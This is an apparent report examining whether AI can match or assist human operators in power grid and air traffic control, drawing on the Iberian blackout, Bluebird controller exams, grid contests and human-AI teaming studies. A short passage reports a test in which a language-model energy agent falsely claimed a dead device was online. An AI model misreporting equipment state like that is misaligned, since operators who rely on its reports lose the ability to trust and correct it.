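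The panel concluded that the measures damped the oscillations but raised the voltage, though it stayed within its permitted range. *Effect of Transmission Line Switching on Damping of Interarea Modes* (Venkatasubramanian, Menuka and colleagues, 2026) reports that operators connected 11 lines. The damping of the faster swing rose from near zero to about 6%, and that of the slower one to about 4%. EPRI, an American electricity research institute, instead found damping close to zero in the periods of oscillation it analysed, and inferred that the plan was relatively ineffective. The measurements may be compatible, since the improvement came at the end of each episode. Red Eléctrica traced the faster swing to a probable malfunction at a solar plant and says that the swing stopped when the plant became stable, so it is hard to know how much the operators' measures helped to end it.

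From 12:32, large renewable plants cut their output by about 500 MW. Spanish rules required them to absorb reactive power in proportion to the power they generated, regardless of the voltage. Albustami and Taha (2025), in *The Iberian Blackout*, calculate that at a typical setting, this cut alone removed about 100 megavars of reactive power absorption. Then a transformer near Granada tripped, removing 355 MW of generation and another 165 megavars of absorption. The voltage rose further and more plants tripped, with each trip making the next more likely.

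Operators had disconnected reactors when voltage was low, and now they needed many of them to bring high voltage down. According to ENTSO-E, about 58% of Spain's reactor capacity was connected at 12:32. Operators had to connect the rest by hand and did not have time. Some conventional power plants also absorbed less reactive power than the rules required.

### Which choices were open-ended?

The response to the oscillations was largely rule-based. Gouverneur (2025) notes in *Blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025* that French and Spanish operators followed a common protocol. Several grid companies in the western United States have had similar procedures since a blackout there in 1996. France's RTE has automated detection. According to *Operational experience with synchrophasor-based oscillation monitoring at RTE France* (2026), its system alerts operators to poorly damped oscillations,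 and they adjust the flow between France and Spain.

A rule to connect lines still leaves operators to choose which ones. Venkatasubramanian and colleagues tested the reverse action, removing lines, on a model of the western American grid in 1996. Removing either of two lines between Oregon and California cut the damping from 4.8% to about 2%. Removing a third line cut it to minus 4.1%, at which swings grow by themselves. Operators therefore can't assume that similar lines will have similar effects.

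Diagnosis was more open-ended. The protocol treated the first swing as a weakness of the grid, but if a malfunctioning plant is the cause, someone has to find it and stop it. Red Eléctrica identified the suspected plant only in its later analysis, when it also found faint traces of the same swing from 10:30. Around 12:22, demand on the high-voltage grid seemed to rise by 845 MW. The company later traced nearly 700 MW of this to a loss of output from small installations, such as rooftop solar panels, that its control room operators could not see.

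Operators also had to decide how much protection against high voltage to give up for better damping. Red Eléctrica says damping took priority, and voltages were low at the time, so raising them looked harmless or even helpful. The choice became harder after 12:22, when the swings had faded and voltages were climbing but nothing had exceeded a limit.

The operators then made a decision that no damping rule prescribed. They judged that the system had lost flexibility and ordered a gas plant in Andalusia to start, because conventional plants could adjust their reactive power as the voltage changed. The plant needed an hour and a half to start, so to have it running by 12:32, they would have had to give the order by 11:02, an hour before the first large oscillation. A few minutes after 11:02, voltages at some substations jumped by about 30 kV and two railway transformers tripped. Red Eléctrica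 later called these events a prelude to the blackout, but an order given in response to them would have been too late to have the plant running by 12:32.

An earlier choice had affected the same margin. According to Gouverneur, a generating unit in Andalusia became unavailable the evening before. Another unit replaced it overnight, but after its morning security assessment, Red Eléctrica concluded that it needed no replacement for the rest of the day. Red Eléctrica (2025) explained that its daily calculations always assumed that power plants would meet their legal obligations. Deciding whether to trust that assumption required judgement, even though the assessment followed a procedure.

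Accounts differ on how new the situation was. ENTSO-E's *28 April Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2025) states that nobody had previously linked cascading voltage rises to a blackout in Europe. Bialek (2026), in a talk at Cambridge, insisted that the rise in voltage was "NOT unexpected", and pointed to slow manual controls and the lack of penalties for plants that failed to help. Albustami and Taha reconcile the two views by arguing that the minute-by-minute course of events was hard to predict, but the weaknesses behind it were visible beforehand. Recognising that the situation was new would have meant noticing that these known weaknesses had combined in a new way.

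No one in the control room had an open-ended decision left to make in the last seconds. Albustami and Taha cite the panel's finding that manual voltage control was too slow for the final 38 seconds. Only automatic equipment could have limited the voltage by then.

### Can AI learn from events that have hardly ever happened?

Sharma and Pursiainen argue that AI handles normal variation well but handles surprises outside its training poorly. In a new situation, it may do nothing, repeat an earlier response or behave erratically. The Iberian blackout seems to fit their argument, since a system trained only on earlier European blackouts would have had no example of this kind to learn from. But human operators have few examples either, as Thomas Marti's long and uneventful career at Swissgrid illustrates.

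Simulation can supply some of the missing experience. Albustami and Taha built a screening method that uses equations to calculate whether an event would trip power plants. They tested it on a simulated grid with 2,000 connection points and weaknesses like Spain's. Before the voltage rose, the method flagged the cut in renewable output that started the simulated collapse. It also flagged 45 of the 73 other events they tested, including every one that proved dangerous in a full simulation. An operator would have had many warnings to sort through.

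The researchers built this test after the blackout, when they knew which mechanism to model, and they have not compared the method with measurements from a real grid, so the test can't show that such a tool would have prevented the collapse. The method also needed voltages from inside the power plants. On four smaller test grids with measurements only from the high-voltage side, it lacked enough data to judge 98% of the plants. An AI without voltages from inside the plants would be missing the same information as an operator.

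General reasoning models offer a stronger reply to the argument from missing examples. Developers train these language models to work through unfamiliar problems in many steps. Such a model would not need examples of a similar blackout to work out that lower exports reduce the load on the lines and that lightly loaded lines raise the voltage, because both facts are in textbooks. If connected to a grid simulator, as in RTE's plan, it could also test its reasoning before advising anyone. However, knowledge of the physics doesn't guarantee that the model would identify voltage as worth investigating while every reading was within limits.

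The shortage of past events is therefore a serious objection to an AI that only imitates past operators, but a weaker objection to one that can reason and simulate. Whether current systems do this reliably has to be tested.

### Does a wider search help?

Software can examine far more remedies than a person can, including more sequences of changes than most operators could compare in a shift. In the TenneT case that Viebahn and colleagues studied, the learned controller did better than a program that picked the best single change at each moment, because it planned a sequence of changes and accounted for how each one affected later choices.

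This helps mainly when someone has already listed the options. A program that searches substation arrangements will not suggest phoning a solar plant or starting a gas plant early unless its designers included those actions. A language-model agent might propose them, though someone would still have to check that they were possible.

A search also needs a way to score the results. If the score includes damping but not voltage margins, a more powerful search may only find a more efficient way to use up those margins. Designers can add voltage margins to the score, but only if they know the margins matter.

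### Unstated knowledge and value judgements

Operators know things no database contains, such as which plant tends to respond late or which field crew is new to a substation. Mussi and colleagues describe railway dispatchers checking an AI's rescheduling proposals against information the system lacks. In Spain, one control centre warned another that a nuclear plant might trip. An AI connected only to grid measurements would not have received that warning.

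A utility can close part of this gap by recording phone calls, shift notes and the reasons for unusual decisions, which a language model can then read. Some expertise is harder to transfer because operators recognise a pattern without being able to say how. Unstated knowledge can also be wrong. For example, operators may treat a power plant as dependable for years because they have never needed its full response.

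Value judgements, such as how much customers should pay to make a rare blackout less likely, pose a different problem. An AI can estimate the cost and the probability and apply a weighting that people have chosen, but its calculations do not establish what the weighting should be. An operator's experience does not establish this either, since years of managing voltage do not make someone an expert on whether a factory matters more than a suburb. The objection to leaving these judgements to AI is therefore a reason to have public rules and someone who has to answer for the decision.

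### Are people good at open-ended decisions?

Human judgement also deteriorates in a crisis, when it is needed most. Sharma and Pursiainen credit people with interpreting context, reframing problems and making moral judgements, but they also cite research showing that stress and overload in a crisis narrow attention and make people less able to handle complexity. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, operators misread the reactor's state and cut back the emergency cooling water it needed. The American operators' habit of testing one action at a time is efficient with familiar problems but risky with new ones.

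The operators in Spain applied the agreed measures within minutes, saw that the system had become less flexible, and sought more voltage support while every voltage was still within limits. The remedy they chose was sensible, but it needed more time than they had. It would be unfair to judge them using knowledge of a mechanism that 49 experts took months to reconstruct.

Blackout reports also give a skewed picture of human performance, because they cover only the days when control failed. Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* summarises a 472-page report on one such day. An operator who improvises successfully and avoids a blackout may leave only a line in the shift log, so nobody can tell from accident reports alone how often people handle surprises well.

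A fair test would therefore compare an AI with real operators who have the same data and the same few minutes to decide. Utilities would also need to know whether those operators keep their skills once AI does more of the routine work.

### Competence and the authority to cut supply

Outperforming operators on all five parts would not by itself give an AI the right to choose whose electricity to cut. Suppose the operator of the two power lines in the earlier example has to disconnect 30 MW of the city's demand. Cutting off an industrial estate, a district with a hospital, or two suburbs in a heatwave would relieve the line equally well. Competence means knowing that each cut would work and estimating its harm. Deciding who bears that harm also requires authority, a right that comes with a duty to answer for the decision.

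Automatic systems already cut supply under plans that people approved in advance. As the frequency fell during the Iberian collapse, these systems first disconnected about 2,000 MW of pumps at hydroelectric plants, then more pumps, and then industrial and other customers. Nobody in the control room chose what to disconnect at the time, because people had already set the order in defence plans that *Modern Power Systems* describes as following EU rules. The systems worked as designed, but the plans, though legitimately authorised, were wrong for this emergency. Disconnecting demand raised the voltage further and could not stop the collapse.

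A regulator could give an AI a similar list of priorities, and for foreseeable shortages that may be enough. In an unforeseen emergency the list may not fit, and someone has to decide whether to depart from it. Sharma and Pursiainen warn that delegating such decisions blurs responsibility among designers, operators, owners and the system itself. A utility can reduce that confusion by naming in advance the person who may depart from the list and will have to justify doing so to the people left without power.

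## Can AI match human operators in tests?

To compare AI with operators, researchers need a test that both can take. Air traffic control already has one, because controllers have to pass simulator exams early in their training. Project Bluebird, a British research partnership, gave two AI agents a version of those exams. Both failed the first time. One later met the standard in three of the four areas, but not in safety.

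The best-known tests for power grids compare programs by how long each keeps a simulated grid running and at what cost. The results are useful for ranking programs, but they do not show how a trained operator would have done.

### The trainee controllers' exam

Project Bluebird is a partnership between the Alan Turing Institute, the University of Exeter and NATS, the company that controls most of the UK's airspace. Existing software warns controllers about possible conflicts between aircraft and predicts flight paths, but controllers still decide what instructions to give. The project's AI agents attempt to make that decision. Carvell, Thomas and colleagues (2026), in *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control*, note that researchers have tried to automate it for more than fifty years. They attribute much of the lack of progress to academic studies that simplify the task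 to suit their methods until it no longer resembles the real one.

Bluebird used the exam that NATS's human trainees take. Their training begins with a five-month course that follows requirements set by the Civil Aviation Authority, the British regulator. Besides classroom lessons, they complete about 30 simulator exercises in a fictional airspace called Medway. They watch a radar screen, keep notes on paper strips and speak their instructions to a colleague who plays the pilots.

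Over a year of workshops with controllers and instructors, the researchers turned this course into a version for machines. Agents can practise on the training exercises as often as they like. The exam exercises stay hidden, as they do for trainees. The exam itself works like this:

1. The agent controls the traffic in three simulations of 30 minutes each, while an instructor watches.
2. The instructor writes a report on each run and grades every competency on a four-point scale, from "not achieved" to "fully achieved".
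3. A certified assessor reads the reports together and decides whether the agent is satisfactory or unsatisfactory in each competency.
4. To pass, the agent must be satisfactory in all of them.

There is no fixed pass mark. A candidate is unlikely to fail for a small, isolated error but may well fail for a repeated flaw in technique. Trainees are under pressure to be nearly perfect because the college expects mostly full marks and the assessor examines every lower grade.

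The agents faced four of the six competencies on the course:

| Competency | What the instructor looks for |
|---|---|
| Safety | Aircraft stay at least 5 nautical miles apart sideways or 1,000 feet apart vertically, and would stay apart even if the controller gave no further instructions |
| Controlling | Well-chosen turns, climbs and descents that allow for what each aircraft can do |
| Planning | Early recognition of conflicts, and preparation for them |
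| Coordination | Each aircraft leaves the sector at the height agreed with the neighbouring one |

The researchers left out communication and human factors, such as a trainee's resilience after a mistake. The agents sent their instructions through a software interface, so they never had to understand a pilot over a noisy radio. The simulator filled in the flight strips for them, and agreements with neighbouring sectors were in place from the start. An agent that passed would therefore have met the standard for only part of what trainees do. Trainees who pass must also complete advanced training before they get a licence.

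### Two agents and two rounds

Neither of the agents that took the exam learned its behaviour from data. Hawk is a decision tree, a long series of if-then rules that the developers wrote after interviewing experts and studying the training materials. One set of rules keeps aircraft apart. Another is meant to shorten routes and get aircraft to their cruising height sooner.

Falcon is an optimiser. It represents each aircraft's path as a series of points and heights, varies them at random, keeps the variations that score best and repeats the process. The score rewards safe, efficient paths, and every plan must also meet the agreed exit conditions. Bluebird's developers have also built agents that use reinforcement learning, but the two published rounds of exams covered only Hawk and Falcon.

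| Was the agent satisfactory in: | Safety? | Controlling? | Planning? | Coordination? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon, January 2025 | No | No | No | Yes |
| Hawk, January 2025 | No | No | No | No |
| Hawk, August 2025 | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Falcon's one satisfactory grade came from the constraint on exit conditions. It scored lower than Hawk for controlling because it tended to pick finely optimised paths where an instructor expects orderly, repeatable technique. Hawk's rules came from controllers, so its solutions looked more familiar. But in three cases in the first round, it let aircraft leave the sector at the wrong height. One was far enough above its agreed height to involve two other sectors, and the assessor noted that Hawk did not tell the aircraft to circle as it descended.

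Richard Cannon, who leads Bluebird's work at NATS, explained the failed first test in an interview for *Exploring the potential of AI* by CANSO, an association of air traffic control organisations. The team had to limit how far ahead one agent could plan so that it could keep up with the exam, and the agent then struggled with long-term planning and teamwork. Cannon concluded that the agent's method was sound and the problem was processing power.

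This can only be part of the explanation. The assessor also failed both agents on safety, and Carvell and colleagues attribute Hawk's later improvement to changes in its rules. After the first round, the developers revised Hawk to detect conflicts earlier, move aircraft into position ahead of time, and give more weight to exit heights. In August, every aircraft in all three exams left at its agreed height, and the assessor found that Hawk consistently planned ahead.

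The instructors' written comments made these repairs possible. A developer can learn little about what to fix from a planning score of 2 out of 4 alone. Instructors commented that Hawk, on its first attempt, made short-term plans without always taking the bigger picture into account, which a developer can turn into a rule.

### Why both agents failed on safety

Neither agent let two aircraft get too close, but both failed because the exam requires controllers to *ensure* separation, which means giving instructions that stay safe even if the wind changes or a pilot responds slowly.

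Suppose one aircraft is flying level at 30,000 feet, and another at 28,000 feet needs to climb to 31,000. Their paths will cross in three minutes. At 1,500 feet a minute the climb takes two minutes, so the second aircraft should be 1,000 feet above the first with a minute to spare. A program that makes no allowance for error in its forecast would order the climb. But if the pilot takes half a minute to respond and the aircraft climbs at only 1,000 feet a minute, it will be at 30,500 feet when the paths cross, 500 feet above the other aircraft and half the required distance. A trainee controller learns to hold the second aircraft at 29,000 feet until the two have passed, or to turn one of them first.

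The assessor recorded that Hawk gave one unsafe instruction and failed six times to ensure separation. Falcon had similar lapses in several scenarios. In most of these cases the outcome would not have revealed the problem, because the simulated aircraft behaved as the agents expected.

This is a good reason for having instructors in the test. Three half-hour exams are far too short to measure rare accidents by counting them. Suppose an agent's true rate was two losses of separation an hour, which would be disastrous in real airspace. The chance that it got through 90 minutes without any would still be

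e^(−2 × 1.5) ≈ 5%,

if the losses occurred independently and at a steady rate. A clean record in the exam therefore rules out only very bad agents. An instructor can see from a single instruction that the agent is relying on luck.

### How far to trust the grades

Instructors' judgements may depend on which instructor is grading. Carvell and colleagues tested this by asking at least seven instructors to grade each of 19 recorded runs, some by trainees and some by agents. Their agreement, measured by Kendall's W, was 0.64 on a scale from 0 (rankings with nothing in common) to 1 (identical rankings). That is well above the agreement the researchers found when they shuffled the scores at random, but low enough that a borderline candidate might do better with a different instructor. Instructors agreed about as much on agents as on trainees, so they did not seem to find agents harder to grade.

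The researchers also checked that Bluebird's simulator reproduced the college's exercises. They replayed trainees' instructions from 46 exam runs and compared the simulated flight paths with the originals. The average error was at most 0.26 nautical miles sideways and 37 feet vertically, which is small compared with the separation limits. In one of the three exams, about 8% of the aircraft strayed further than the instructors thought acceptable, and the researchers checked these by hand for conflicts that the error might have created or removed.

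The comparison with people remains indirect. The agents had to meet a standard that trainees must also meet, but the published results include no comparison with a particular group of trainees, let alone with licensed controllers during a busy period.

### The live trial planned for 2026

Bluebird next planned a much closer comparison through a shadow trial, in which an AI receives live data and makes decisions that researchers record but nobody carries out. According to the journalists Karp and Iannotta, flight data would leave the control centre at Swanwick, in southern England, through a one-way connection. An agent would use the data to direct simulated aircraft in a "digital twin", a detailed computer model of the airspace, and the researchers would compare its performance with that of the controllers on duty.

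In an earlier trial with recorded traffic, an agent controlled the airspace between 20,000 and 30,000 feet above London while human controllers handled the layer above and then commented on the agent's work. The Turing Institute called the results promising. Some of the most useful comments were about the simulator, for example that aircraft entered from an unrealistic direction.

Even with live data, a shadow trial cannot fully test the agent's decisions. If the agent tells a simulated aircraft to turn left while the controller tells the real one to descend, the two aircraft follow different paths. Researchers then have to rely on the simulator alone to predict where the agent's choice would have led, and an error in the simulated wind or climb rate could make a poor decision look good. This is one reason the project has put so much work into modelling uncertainty in flight paths.

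The trial does not appear to have taken place yet. At the start of 2026, *A framework for assuring the accuracy and fidelity* (Keane, Pepper and colleagues, 2026) still described it as an aim, and the ability to receive live data was still in development. In March, NATS's *Award winning AI research for the future of UK airspace* (2026) reported two prizes for the project but did not mention a live trial. The company headlines in NATS's *Investor Centre* from June to November include another award for Bluebird but no trial. NATS may have held one without announcing it, but it publicises the project's awards and would probably publicise a trial too.

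*A Future Capabilities Agent for Tactical Air Traffic Control* (2026) describes another agent that the researchers plan to put through the same kind of exam. Project Bluebird has also released *BluebirdATC*, an open-source version of its simulator that outsiders can use to train their own agents, and has announced a competition for them. *Will AI help air traffic controllers keep planes flying safely* (2026), written by a Project Bluebird researcher for Stuff, focuses on agents that work alongside controllers and always show which aircraft they took into account. This fits the original plan, which the Turing Institute described to Karp and Iannotta. The team would first see how far it could get with an independent controller, then step back to more realistic uses.

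### Keeping a simulated grid running

Grid researchers have tested learned controllers mainly through contests. France's grid operator, RTE, and its research partners have run the Learning to Run a Power Network contests since 2019. Each contestant submits a program that operates a simulated grid in five-minute steps, or 2,016 steps per simulated week. The program can reconnect lines, change the connections inside substations and change generators' output. A line trips if the program leaves it overloaded for too long, and the run ends early if the grid collapses.

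The organisers of the 2020 contest, Marot, Donnot and colleagues (2021), describe the scoring in *Learning to Run a Power Network Challenge*. They add up the cost of the whole scenario:

total cost = operating costs up to a blackout + a much higher cost for every step after it.

Operating costs consist of the energy lost in the lines and the price of any redispatch. The organisers then convert the total into a score, using four fixed points:

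| Score | What earns it |
|---|---|
| −100 | A blackout at the first step |
| 0 | The same cost as a program that does nothing |
| 80 | The cost of finishing the scenario with ordinary losses and no redispatch |
| 100 | The same, with losses a fifth lower |

A small example shows how the score behaves. Take a scenario of 100 steps in which each step costs 1 unit while the grid is running and 21 units after a blackout. A program that does nothing loses the grid after 40 steps:

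40 × 1 + 60 × 21 = 1,300 units, which sets the zero point.

Finishing with ordinary losses costs 100 units and earns 80 points. A controller that keeps the grid up for only 70 steps has a cost of 70 + 30 × 21 = 700 units, halfway between 1,300 and 100, so it earns 40 points. A controller that finishes all 100 steps but spends 3 extra units on redispatch at each one has a cost of 400 units and earns 60 points.

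The controller that blacked out the grid thus gets two-thirds as many points as the one that kept it running. This is sensible for a contest, because partial credit helps developers track their progress. But a utility choosing a tool would want the number of blackouts reported separately.

In one track of the 2020 contest, a simulated opponent disconnected lines without warning. In another, the mix of renewable power varied. A team from the Chinese company Baidu won both, with about 59 points in the first and about 26 in the second. Its program used a learned policy to shortlist actions, then tried each in the simulator before choosing one. The organisers described one of its performances as super-human. But no point on the scoring scale corresponds to a trained operator, so the score alone can't support a claim about people in general.

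The contest also differs from a control room in ways that favour the programs. They test their actions on a simulator that closely matches the grid they are running, and no operator has such a simulator. The scoring also does not require the grid to satisfy the N-1 rule at every step. A program can run the two lines from the earlier example at 70 and 60 MW without lowering its score, unless one of them fails. An operator may not run them that way.

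*RL2Grid* (Marchesini and colleagues, 2025) is a more standardised test built on the same French simulation software. In the earlier contests, entrants chose their own training rewards and which actions their controllers could take, which made it hard to tell whether a better result came from a better learning method. RL2Grid sets both for everyone and scores controllers mainly on survival, the share of the scenario they complete before the grid fails. A controller that lasts 1,512 of the 2,016 steps in a week would score 75%.

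The designers worked with grid operators and built some of the operators' habits into the test, such as leaving the grid alone while no line is near its limit. They also added versions with explicit safety constraints, so that a controller can't make up for breaking a limit by doing well elsewhere. They tried the standard reinforcement-learning methods and concluded that real grids will need new ones.

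### Language models and faults

A learned grid controller gets its readings in a fixed format and picks from a fixed set of actions. A language-model agent can also query a device, read an error message and try a repair, which is closer to what a human operator does when something stops working.

In November 2026, researchers tested nine language models in 810 runs to see how well they handled outages as home energy agents, which manage a household's energy devices. The best model fixed about 95% of the faults. One model reported that a dead device was online.

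In a control room, that false report could do more harm than a failed repair. An operator who knows that a circuit breaker has failed can work around it and send a crew. If the agent reports it as working, the operator may rely on it an hour later to isolate a damaged line. Tests of agents that report on equipment should therefore score the accuracy of their reports as well as their repairs, and operators need a way to check the equipment's state without going through the agent.

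The test used small models and simulated devices. A larger model might well do better, while real devices, with loose cables and drifting readings, might be harder to repair. The result is useful mainly as a comparison among small models and as an example of how an agent can mislead the person it works for.

The small number of cases limits these tests, as it did the controllers' exams. Researchers tested another language-model agent, GridDebugAgent, on 39 failure cases. Even if an agent solved all 39, its true failure rate on similar problems could be about 7%, because an agent with that rate would solve all 39 about one time in twenty. Researchers would need about 3,000 cases without a failure to show with 95% confidence that an agent fails less than once in a thousand cases.

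### Open-ended work outside the control room

The best recent evidence on less well-defined tasks comes from office work. Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, gave six recent models tasks drawn from its own staff's work and had people grade the results. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026) reports that no model met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task. Graded against that standard, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, although the two are roughly level on Epoch's index of benchmark results. A utility that chose between them by their benchmark scores would have missed this difference.

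The models did best on better-defined work, where two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble picking out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people.

Some of these weaknesses matter for the parts of open-ended decisions described earlier. Inventing options requires going beyond existing ideas. Working out what is happening requires picking the few important readings out of thousands, as the operators in Spain had to when voltages began to climb. Operators also tend to start with their first idea, but a model that prefers its own answer to a better one may be slower to give up its first one.

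These results may not apply to a control room, because writing a research report takes hours or days and has no single correct outcome, while an operator gets feedback from the grid within minutes. A model that writes a dull report might still be good at finding a safe way to restore power. Epoch AI also judged the work by its own standards, and another employer might have been satisfied with it.

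### Where AI matches people and where the evidence is missing

The tests cover four types of decision, and only two of them include a human standard:

| Type of decision | AI tested | Yardstick | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separating aircraft in a training sector | Hand-written rules and an optimiser | Pass standard for trainee controllers | Satisfactory in three areas of four, but not in safety |
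| Relieving overloads on a simulated grid | Learned controllers | A program that does nothing | About 59 points out of 100 with an opponent, in 2020 |
| Repairing faults in home energy devices | Nine small language models | Faults fixed | About 95% |
| Research and analysis | Six recent language models | Standard expected of Epoch AI's staff | None met it, though two matched a contractor on one task |

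AI comes closest to matching human operators when the goal is clear and someone has listed the possible actions. Hawk planned, controlled and coordinated well enough for a trainee in the exercises it was given. Programs can also search combinations of substation changes far faster than operators can, as in the TenneT case.

Hawk is worse than people at allowing for things that might go wrong. Its lapses occurred in ordinary traffic, with no emergency. Trainees have to master this skill within five months. Developers can probably write better rules for it, as they did for planning. They could also require a safety margin in every instruction, though this would make routes longer and climbs slower.

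There is least evidence about the decisions that matter most in a crisis. The Bluebird exams test the basics of the job, and the developers of its simulator still have to set up emergencies such as a radio failure by hand. In the 2020 grid contest, the opponent caused unexpected events, but the organisers had fixed the available actions in advance and used the scoring formula to set how cost was weighed against security. The programs also had no way to request human help, so the contest could not test whether they would request it at the right times.

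Most of the AI in the control-room tests is also old or simple by current standards. Hawk was a set of hand-written rules when it failed in August 2025, and the contest scores are for controllers from 2020. Neither result gives much reason to think that a current frontier model would fail in the same way if it could test its plans in a simulator, but frontier models' results in other fields do not show that it would pass. Outsiders can now test such a model on air traffic with Bluebird's open-source simulator, but they would still need experienced instructors to judge whether it had ensured separation or had only been lucky.

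## Do operators and AI together do better than either alone?

Researchers judge a team of a person and an AI by two standards. Human augmentation means the person does better with the AI than without it. Human-AI synergy means the team does better than either the person or the AI alone. A tool can achieve augmentation without synergy when it helps the person but would have made better decisions by itself.

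Most experiments have found augmentation without synergy. Few of them used control-room tasks, and fewer still tested trained operators.

### Why synergy is harder to achieve

Suppose an AI recommends a remedy in 100 cases of congestion and is right in 90. The operator, who would have been right in 80 cases without help, reviews every recommendation. The operator corrects 5 of the AI's 10 errors, but also overturns 9 of its 90 right answers and replaces them with wrong ones. The team's score is

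90 + 5 − 9 = 86.

The operator scores 80 alone and 86 with the AI, but the AI alone would have scored 90. The team can beat the AI only if the operator corrects more of the AI's errors than they introduce by overturning its right answers.

This gets harder as the AI improves. Let *a* be the share of cases in which the AI is right, *p* the share of its errors that the operator corrects, and *q* the share of its right answers that the operator overturns. The team's accuracy is

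a + (1 − a)p − aq,

which is higher than *a* only if

p / q > a / (1 − a).

For an AI that is right 90% of the time, the right-hand side is 9. The operator has to be more than nine times as likely to correct a wrong answer as to overturn a right one. In the example the operator corrects 50% of the wrong answers and overturns 10% of the right ones, a ratio of only 5. An operator who always catches half of the AI's errors has less and less room for mistakes:

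| AI's accuracy | Share of right answers the operator can overturn before the team falls below the AI |
|---|---|
| 70% | 21% |
| 90% | 5.6% |
| 99% | 0.5% |

These scores count every mistake equally, which a grid company would not do. If the 5 corrected errors would have caused blackouts and the 9 overturned correct answers led only to unnecessary redispatch, 86 is a better result than 90. The team does less harm than the AI alone if the average corrected error would have done more than 1.8 times (9 ÷ 5) as much harm as overturning the average correct answer did.

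In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) similarly judge human oversight by how much it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. They list three aims: taking over when the AI fails, detecting its errors, and synergy, which they treat as the most demanding. They also warn that overseers can introduce their own errors, as the operator in the example did nine times.

### What the experiments found on average

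*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. To compare results across different tasks, the researchers used Hedges' g, which divides the difference in average performance by the standard deviation of the scores. If scores on a test have a standard deviation of 10 points, a g of −0.23 means that the human-AI team scored 2.3 points lower on average.

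That was the average result against the better of the two. Against people alone, the teams did better by 0.64.

Teams did worse than the better partner alone (−0.27) in decision tasks, where participants chose from a fixed set of options, but better (+0.19) in creation tasks, such as writing a text or making an image. The difference between the two kinds of task was statistically significant, though there were only 34 results for creation tasks, so the gain there may be due to chance. Choosing a substation arrangement from a list is a decision task, while drafting a plan to restore power after a blackout is closer to a creation task.

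The relative strength of the partners mattered even more. When people were better than the AI, teams beat both by 0.46. When the AI was better, teams fell short of it by 0.54. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with an experiment that used the same design and an equally accurate AI for different tasks:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
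| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

In the review task, people overturned the AI's right answers more often than they corrected its errors, by 4 in every 100 cases. In the bird task, corrections exceeded wrongly overturned answers by 17 in every 100. The researchers suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI.

There was some reason to hope that newer AI would do better in teams. *Confirmation bias* (2025) points out that the 2024 analysis found no overall gain or loss when limited to studies from 2022 and 2023. The latest evidence does not support that hope. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to find and read experiments with generative AI, the kind that produces text or images. Their October 2026 results cover 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier analysis:

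| | 2024 analysis | 2026 analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Type of AI | Mostly traditional | Generative |
| Team compared with people alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
| Team compared with the better of the two | −0.23 | −0.35 |

The second comparison in the 2026 analysis rests on much less evidence than the first, because only 171 of the 1,955 results included a measurement of the AI alone. The rest can't show whether the person made the AI's decisions better or worse. Leaving out unusual experiments reduces the loss to −0.20. The AI agents may also have misread some papers, since the researchers checked only 30 at each stage.

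### Did the experiments give people a fair chance?

In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) argue that the 2024 result is too pessimistic because most participants had no way to learn when the AI was reliable. They reviewed the 74 papers behind that result and found that the typical study gave participants one session of about 30 cases, with no practice and no feedback on whether their answers were right. Only 10 of the papers included such feedback.

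Feedback seemed to matter most when the AI explained its advice. In those studies, teams that received feedback beat the better partner by 0.30, while teams that received none fell short by 0.31. The loss is well supported, but the gain is uncertain, with a plausible range from −0.18 to 0.48. No study gave feedback to some participants and withheld it from others, so the teams with feedback may have done better for other reasons. Berger and colleagues call for experiments that test the effect of feedback directly.

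If they are right, teams of operators and AI are better suited to some control-room tasks than to others. An operator who overrules an AI on balancing energy sees the result within minutes. But most remedies for congestion guard against a line failure that doesn't happen. When no line fails, an operator who rejected the AI's plan never finds out whether the grid would have survived a failure without it. A utility could supply the missing feedback by simulating the failure the next day, with and without the plan.

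### How far do these results apply to operators?

Many of the participants were students or crowdworkers, who do small online tasks for pay, though some were doctors. The 2024 analysis found no significant difference between types of participant. In the 2026 analysis, Vaccaro and colleagues found that crowdworkers gained less from AI than others did. We can't infer much from either finding about experienced control-room operators, who know the system and have to answer for the outcome.

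Results also varied so widely between experiments that the average poorly predicts the result in any one control room. But experts, like students, can improve on an AI's answers only if they correct more wrong ones than they overturn right ones, and it probably matters for experts too whether the person or the AI is better at the task. Controllers are still better than an agent such as Hawk at keeping aircraft apart, and teams have tended to gain when the person is stronger. AI is faster and more thorough at searching combinations of substation changes, so an operator who overrules it there is more likely to make the result worse, unless the operator knows something the program doesn't.

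Medicine offers more evidence on trained professionals. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 140 studies, reports that most found benefits for teams, particularly in interpreting diagnostic tests. But the studies defined effectiveness inconsistently and usually measured performance on a short task rather than patient outcomes.

### Three kinds of support in a simulated chemical plant

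The experiment that most resembled a control room used a simulated formaldehyde plant with 80 alarms. In *Exploring the Influence of Human System Interfaces*, Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2024) divided 92 volunteers into four equal groups. Two groups had procedures on paper, and one of these also had alarms colour-coded by priority. The third group had colour-coded alarms and on-screen procedures. The fourth had the same plus an AI that diagnosed the fault and recommended what to do. After an hour of training, everyone dealt with three equipment failures, including a broken pressure controller on a methanol tank.

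The AI made people faster in the first two failures. In the first, participants with its advice switched the faulty valve to manual control after 107 seconds on average, compared with 276 seconds for those who had only the on-screen procedures. In the second, the times were 63 seconds with the AI and 267 without it. In the third and most complex failure, the difference was too small to rule out chance.

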